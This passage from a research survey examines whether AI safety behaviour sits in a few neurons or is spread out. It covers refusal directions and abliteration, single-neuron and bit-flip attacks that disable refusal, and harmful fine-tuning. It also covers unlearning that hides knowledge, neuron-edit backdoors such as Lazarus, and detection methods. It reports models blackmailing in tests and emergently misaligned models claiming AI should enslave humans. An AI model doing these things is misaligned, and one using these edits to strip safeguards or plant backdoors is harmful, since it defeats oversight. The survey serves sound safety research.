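| nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| top-ranked "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| random positions in the same kind of matrix | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| a low-rank update to these matrices | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Guessing would give about 25 percent. Training the top 100 or 8,192 weights gave almost the same result as training 4,096, and including each weight's neighbors in the matrix didn't help. In OLMo-7B, training the selected weights lowered accuracy from 73.3 to about 26 percent. Deleting two super weights from that model had left accuracy at 60.5 percent, so training did more damage on this test.

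The size of the training steps probably explains much of the collapse. The optimizer moves each weight by up to roughly the learning rate at every step, however important the weight is. Three passes through 2,251 questions in batches of 16 take about 420 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.0001 a weight can move by about 0.04 in total. That change shifts the weight's coordinate of the residual stream by 0.04 if its neuron has an activation of 1, but by 40 if the activation is 1,000. Most coordinates are only about 1 in size.

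Subramanian and colleagues used only one learning rate, so a much smaller one might have avoided the collapse. They also ran the random-position control only once, on the smaller model. And a list of thousands of "super weights" must be mostly ordinary weights, since their search found only nine positions that caused the largest spikes on each of 1,000 texts. The experiment is still good evidence that a weight's importance doesn't make it a good place to edit.

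The updates that worked barely changed the super weights. The standard form of LoRA, which makes low-rank changes to the attention matrices, improved accuracy without altering the MLP weights. LoRA had no critical positions of its own either. When Subramanian and colleagues froze the 1,000 positions LoRA had changed most and trained again, accuracy was 62.77 percent, compared with 62.72 percent without the freeze.

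### Installing refusal by deleting rows

Location matters more when an edit can only delete weights. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tried to make chat models refuse more harmful requests by setting rows of the models' weight matrices to zero, with no training. Each row holds the weights that produce one of the matrix's outputs. Most of the rows they selected feed MLP neurons, and zeroing such a row silences its neuron.

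To choose the rows, they compared the model's scores for words that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") and words that open a compliant reply ("Sure"). They estimated how much each row favored compliance on harmful requests and subtracted the same estimate for matched harmless requests. They also penalized rows important for ordinary text, then deleted the highest-ranked rows.

Deleting rows can add a behavior like refusal because refusal competes with compliance. If refusal scores 3 on a harmful request and compliance scores 5, removing rows that contribute 3 points to compliance lowers it to 2, which leaves refusal ahead. The edit therefore relies on a tendency to refuse that the model already has.

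As a control, they deleted equally many random rows in each layer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused afterward:

| Topic | Rows deleted | Chosen rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

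The unedited model refused 48.8 percent of the hate requests, so deleting random rows made it refuse less often. Deleting the rows with the highest average activity reduced refusals further, to 12.4 percent, which is another case where strongly active units aren't the ones that produce the behavior. Eswar and colleagues chose the number of rows and the size of the penalty to maximize refusals, which gives the chosen rows some advantage over the controls. But nearby settings lowered the results by only 10 to 20 points, which is smaller than the gaps of 46 to 77 points in the table.

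The hate and crime edits were only partly specific. The edited model refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless requests and still wrote fluently, but on a harder set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. Accuracy on school math problems also fell by 22 to 34 points. The medical and legal edits removed a tenth of all rows and ruined the model's general ability, so we can conclude little from their refusal rates.

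Even a smaller edit, which deletes 2 percent of the eligible rows in Llama-3.1-8B, removes about 27,000 of roughly 1.4 million. Other sets of rows can also work. Two ranking methods both installed refusal, but of all the rows that either one put in its top 1 percent, only 3 to 6 percent were chosen by both. Deleting the chosen rows as a group is sufficient to produce the behavior, but Eswar and colleagues explicitly don't claim that those rows are necessary or unique.

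### Hiding knowledge and removing it

*Unlearning* aims to make a model lose a body of knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, while keeping everything else. Researchers often measure it with multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). A model that has unlearned the subject should do badly on them. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to stand in for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and removed especially sensitive material.

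A model can also fail a test of knowledge it still has. Suppose many neurons together give the right answer a score of 4, and unlearning adds −5 whenever the subject comes up. The right answer now scores −1, so the model gets the question wrong, although every neuron that supplied the answer still works. Nobody could distinguish this from real forgetting by looking only at the test results.

Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available models that had been through cybersecurity unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Where unlearning generalized, they compared the mechanism to a backdoor, a learned response that certain inputs trigger. One would expect knowledge to be hidden in this way if facts depend on many neurons along several paths, because training stops once the test answers are wrong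 enough, and suppressing an answer takes less change than dismantling everything that contributes to it.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell et al. (2024) tried to make a model fail biology questions by changing individual sparse autoencoder features. Setting the features to zero was ineffective. They had to make them negative, which pushes against the knowledge instead of only removing the features' contribution. Changing a single feature could make the model fail some of the questions with few side effects on other subjects. Suppressing knowledge of more topics required changing several features at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method.

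Developers can also choose where knowledge goes before the model learns it. Anthropic and the company AE Studio tested a method called GRAM, which adds groups of extra neurons to every layer, one group for each category of *dual-use* knowledge (knowledge with both helpful and harmful uses). When the model trains on text from one category, only that category's group changes, and developers can later remove the group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* likewise describes modules that developers can switch on or off to control what a model knows.

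With GRAM, an editor wouldn't need causal tracing, because training determines where the knowledge is stored. But GRAM would still face a problem that *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* raises for unlearning in general: a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information into something harmful. Those pieces may not appear in any category of dangerous text, so removing a category's neurons could leave all of them in place.

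## What concentration means for the robustness of alignment

If a developer can make a model refuse more harmful requests by editing a small part of it, someone else can make it refuse fewer. How dangerous that is depends on who, or what, can change the model's units.

### Who can change a unit

Anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model can delete, steer or retrain any part of it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusal. Some have millions of downloads.

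Someone who uses a hosted model, such as a chatbot on a company's website, can normally change only the text it reads. That text affects the model's activations, but the user can't set a particular neuron to a particular value. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which changes weights the customers never see. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and coworkers found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened the safety training somewhat.

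Developers can also damage a safety behavior by accident when they compress a model. *Pruning* deletes weights that seem unimportant. If developers judge importance on ordinary text, which contains few harmful requests, the weights that produce refusals may seem unimportant too. Attackers can also exploit compression that stores weights with fewer bits. Kazuki Egashira and coworkers (2024) built models that behaved well at full precision and badly after this kind of compression.

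Hardware faults can change single weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. A random flip like this is more likely to break the whole model than to remove only its refusals. But an attacker can choose which bits to flip, and in *PrisonBreak* (2024), Zachary Coalson and coworkers disabled refusal in several open models by flipping at most 25 bits.

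Evidence about single units therefore applies most directly to open models. For a hosted model, it matters mainly if an attacker gains access to the stored weights or a fault corrupts them.

### What controls refusal

In 2024 Andy Arditi and coworkers found that refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, depended heavily on one direction in the residual stream. Removing the stream's component along that direction made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones.

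Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes *cones* of refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every vector of the form

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another. Adding any vector in the cone makes the model more likely to refuse. All the tested models had cones with several dimensions, up to five.

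A model can have several refusal directions and still stop refusing when it loses one. Suppose it refuses when its activation's components along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 4, and a harmful request produces 3 along each. Removing either component leaves 3, so the model complies. Adding 5 along either direction makes it refuse a harmless request. Someone who tested only one direction could easily mistake it for the only refusal direction.

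Kazemi, Chegini and Safi have since reported, in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, that single neurons can also control refusal. They tested seven models from two families, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. They distinguish refusal neurons, which control whether a model expresses harmful knowledge, from concept neurons, which encode that knowledge. Suppressing any one of the refusal neurons they identified bypassed refusal on a range of harmful requests. Amplifying a single concept neuron could make a model produce harmful content in reply to an innocent prompt. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that individual neurons mediate safety alignment, and that it isn't robustly distributed across the weights.

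This result is good evidence that refusal is fragile, but weaker evidence that so few neurons produce it. Suppressing a neuron can mean silencing it or forcing its activation far in the opposite direction, and only silencing it tests whether refusal depends on it. In Liu's steering experiments, refusal changed only when the added vector was about half as long as the residual stream vector, and a vector that large can outweigh the effect of thousands of neurons that promote refusal.

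How researchers detect refusals also matters. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) identifies 50 neurons that control the format of a model's refusals, but not whether it refuses. According to Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, a summary from Palo Alto Networks, Qwen3-4B has 350,208 neurons, and removing these 50 changed the format of the reply on 80 percent of 520 harmful prompts. A researcher who detected refusals by searching for a stock phrase might have counted about 416 successful attacks, even if the model had refused every time in different words.

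A neuron could fully control refusal without containing the model's values or its knowledge of right and wrong, just as the neuron that switches Qwen3-4B to Chinese doesn't contain the Chinese language. Jiachen Zhao and coworkers (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model that has stopped refusing may still represent the request as harmful. Refusal is only one part of good conduct. Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's emotion experiments, for example, wasn't a failure to refuse a user's request, and it varied with directions such as "desperate" and "calm".

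### How much of a model safety training changes

Several studies from around 2024 traced safety to a small share of a model, though not to single neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that patching the activations of about 5 percent of neurons restored over 90 percent of safety performance without affecting general ability. In a model the size of Qwen3-8B, 5 percent would be about 22,000 neurons. Many of these neurons also matter for helpfulness, but helpfulness requires different activations, which may explain why safety training can make a model less helpful.

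*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* attributes safety to less than 1 percent of a model's parameters, mostly in attention layers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that could be up to 80 million. These parameters differ between languages, so a safety mechanism that works in English may not protect the model in other languages.

Boyi Wei and coworkers (2024) found that deleting about 3 percent of the weights in Llama 2 chat models removed much of their safety while leaving most of their general ability. Fine-tuning could still remove the safety behavior even when they froze those weights. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) explains why freezing may not be enough. A frozen neuron keeps its weights, but its input comes from a residual stream that other, trainable parts of the model continue to change. If its input on harmful requests changes from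 3 to −3, for example, the neuron stops activating on those requests.

Qi and coworkers found that safety training of that period was also shallow in that it mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply. A model that had begun to comply with a harmful request would therefore usually continue.

Most of these studies used models that are now old. The single-neuron results show that refusal is still easy to disrupt in some later open models, but they don't show this for the largest hosted models, whose weights outside researchers can't edit.

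A behavior in a newer model can be hard to trace, as with Google DeepMind's Gemini. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model on example replies. Filtering out examples of an unwanted trait often fails to remove it. Engels and Nanda removed two traits, a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date, by having a different model write the replies to small sets of prompts. Dropping those prompts instead did not remove the traits.

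The difference resembles the one between ablating a neuron and steering with it. Dropping an example removes one contribution among many, whereas a reply from another model may train the model against the trait. But these experiments changed the training data, so they don't measure how many neurons or weights the traits depend on.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas the training data never mentioned. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It didn't happen when the training prompts said the code was for a computer security class, so insecure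 code alone can't explain it.

Anna Soligo and coworkers (2025) found that models trained on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction in the residual stream. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing the direction at every layer lowered one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 percent to 0.25 percent.

In the same experiments, the vector that fine-tuning added had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, so 0.16 percent of its squared length lay along that direction. Removing this overlap lowered misalignment only from 17 to 13 percent. Later layers must therefore have turned a mostly different signal into the misalignment direction. This supports the view that fine-tuning activates something the model had already learned, although the researchers caution that misalignment may have more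 than one dimension.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites evidence that persona vectors appear early in pretraining, and that vectors extracted at that stage can still steer the finished model. Later fine-tuning could therefore bring out a bad character that the model had already learned from its training data.

In 2025 Miles Wang and coworkers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that only 7 to 27 percent of features changed during aligned or misaligned fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while those for refusal, responding to a crisis, empathetic language and the assistant's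 identity became less active.

Seven percent of a dictionary of 65,000 features would be about 4,500 features, so this is less concentrated than it may sound. Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment and dealt with things like conversation structure. The feature labels come from automated explanations that researchers sorted by hand, so causal claims about a feature need a steering test.

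*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another explanation, in which the model loses some of its ability to keep different characters distinct. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in other roles as the base model did. If the assistant still became harmful, a collapse of the other characters couldn't be the cause. The cause matters for repair, because suppressing one bad persona wouldn't restore a lost ability.

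### Why fine-tuning reuses neurons

Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. Researchers had deliberately given the fine-tuned models backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits through *subliminal learning*, in which training on seemingly unrelated data from another model passes on that model's traits. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. For example, it might make a neuron for deceit active in more situations without changing what the neuron adds to the stream.

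*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* reports a similar result for a useful behavior. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they notice a mistake and try again. In a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B, a direction already present in the original model could trigger backtracking.

A very simple network shows why training tends to favor what is already there. In Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, the networks are *diagonal linear networks*, where the strength of each feature is a product of two weights, $w = uv$. If $g$ is the rate at which the loss rises with $w$, small training steps change the feature's strength at the rate

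$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -g\,(u^2 + v^2).$$

For an established feature with $u = v = 1$, the factor in parentheses is 2. For an undeveloped one with $u = v = 0.01$, it is 0.0002, so the established feature changes 10,000 times as fast. Anguita and colleagues show that reuse also depends on the relative size of the initial weights in different layers. It's unclear how much of their theory applies to transformers.

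*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) seems to contradict the evidence for reuse. It lists the 200 most important neurons for three tasks in a base model and in its *instruct* version, which was trained further to follow instructions. Only 8.5 to 29 percent of the neurons on the instruct model's list were also on the base model's, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons.

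But this overlap is far greater than chance. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, the two lists shared 17 neurons. The model has 131,072 neurons, so two random lists of 200 would share about 0.3. Even random lists drawn mostly from the last three layers, as the real ones are, would share only about one. A neuron can also drop off the list without changing its function, because other neurons now matter more. So fine-tuning may reuse neurons' existing functions while changing which neurons a task relies on most.

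If fine-tuning reuses the base model's neurons, the fine-tuned model would be easier to audit, because descriptions of those neurons would remain useful. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in their test models. But those models may be unusually easy cases, because narrow fine-tuning leaves conspicuous traces in a model's activations. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removes most of these traces.

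### Training a mechanism to withstand damage

If removing one direction disables a model's refusal, developers can try to spread refusal more widely. Harethah Abu Shairah and coworkers (2025) trained small models to explain why a request was harmful before refusing it, which spreads the refusal over more of the reply. When they removed the refusal direction, refusal rates fell by at most 10 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary models. They report that the training did little harm to general ability.

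Lei Yu and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction during part of training, so the model had to learn to refuse without it. Like dropout, this method encourages the model to develop backups only for the kind of damage simulated in training.

Qi and coworkers addressed shallow safety training by training on examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the success rate of attacks that start the model's reply with compliant words from about 50 percent to under 5 percent. The model remained vulnerable to other attacks, including fine-tuning by a sufficiently determined attacker.

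Adding backup refusal mechanisms can also cause more unnecessary refusals. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 4. A single mechanism adds 6 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. If the developer replaces it with three mechanisms that each add half as much, the scores become 9 and 4.5. The model still refuses harmful requests after losing any one mechanism, because their score only falls to 6, but with all three intact it refuses the harmless requests too. Raising the threshold to 5 would fix this example. In real models the scores for the two kinds of request overlap, so a developer has to measure refusals on both.

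Resisting further training is harder than resisting deletion. Rishub Tamirisa and coworkers (2024) built safeguards by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. These safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of real fine-tuning but somewhat reduced general ability. Qi and coworkers later showed that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat them.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and coworkers filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But a developer has to filter the data before training starts, and the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Filtering also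 protects only against misuse of the knowledge it removes, and doesn't, for example, make a model honest.

### Detecting changed neurons

A small edit can add a dangerous behavior as well as remove a safe one. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a technique that hides a backdoor in an AI agent that makes the agent carry out an attacker's command when a certain trigger appears. They implanted the backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. An attacker must be able to alter the stored weights to use the technique, and Microsoft hasn't seen it used in a real attack.

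Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits by inspecting a model's weights. But reliable detection requires comparing those weights with the originals, so a company needs a trustworthy copy of the original weights. According to Pogorelec, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implant tends to make large changes to a few weight vectors.

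The total size of the change may not show this difference. If fine-tuning moves each of a million weight vectors by 0.001, the combined change has a length of √1,000,000 × 0.001, or 1. An implant that moves ten vectors by 0.3 each has a length of √10 × 0.3, or about 0.95. The totals are almost equal, but the implant's largest single change is 300 times as large.

An attacker who trains a backdoor into the model can avoid this signature, because training spreads the changes over many weights, as legitimate fine-tuning does. Comparison with the original is also less useful for abliterated models, which differ from their originals by design. Harabor and colleagues worry that someone could add a backdoor to such a model unnoticed.

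They tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They built a direction from six questions Anthropic had used for a probe that detects when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. As with the flattery example, a direction that is good for detecting a behavior may be poor at controlling it.

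### Concentrated or distributed safety

A developer who knows that one direction or a few neurons control a safety behavior can monitor them continuously with little extra computation. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* uses the activations of its safety neurons to detect unsafe replies before the model writes them. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

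Concentration can also make repair easier. Wang and coworkers at OpenAI restored alignment in an emergently misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. GRAM relies on the same advantage by storing dual-use knowledge in removable groups of neurons.

The drawback of publishing which neurons to watch is that an attacker with the weights then knows which ones to change. Having several refusal neurons doesn't make refusal more robust if the model needs all of them to refuse. If it needs five, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, refusal fails 4.9 percent of the time.

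A distributed mechanism avoids this problem but is harder to inspect. Someone who checks one neuron may find nothing wrong even though small changes to thousands of others have added up to a large change in behavior. Better tools may reduce this disadvantage, as they did for the distributed recall of facts that Shone and Dunlap traced. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's activations into words without labeled examples. A monitor can also be simple when a behavior depends on thousands of neurons, because it can measure their combined activity along a single direction.

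The case for concentrating the mechanism is fairly strong in a hosted model, because the developer can monitor it and outsiders normally can't edit it. In an open model, spreading the mechanism across many units is worthwhile as protection against compression and crude edits, but the evidence so far suggests that it won't stop a determined person from retraining the model. Spreading can also protect unwanted behavior. *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) trained backdoors into models, and some of them survived safety training meant to remove them.
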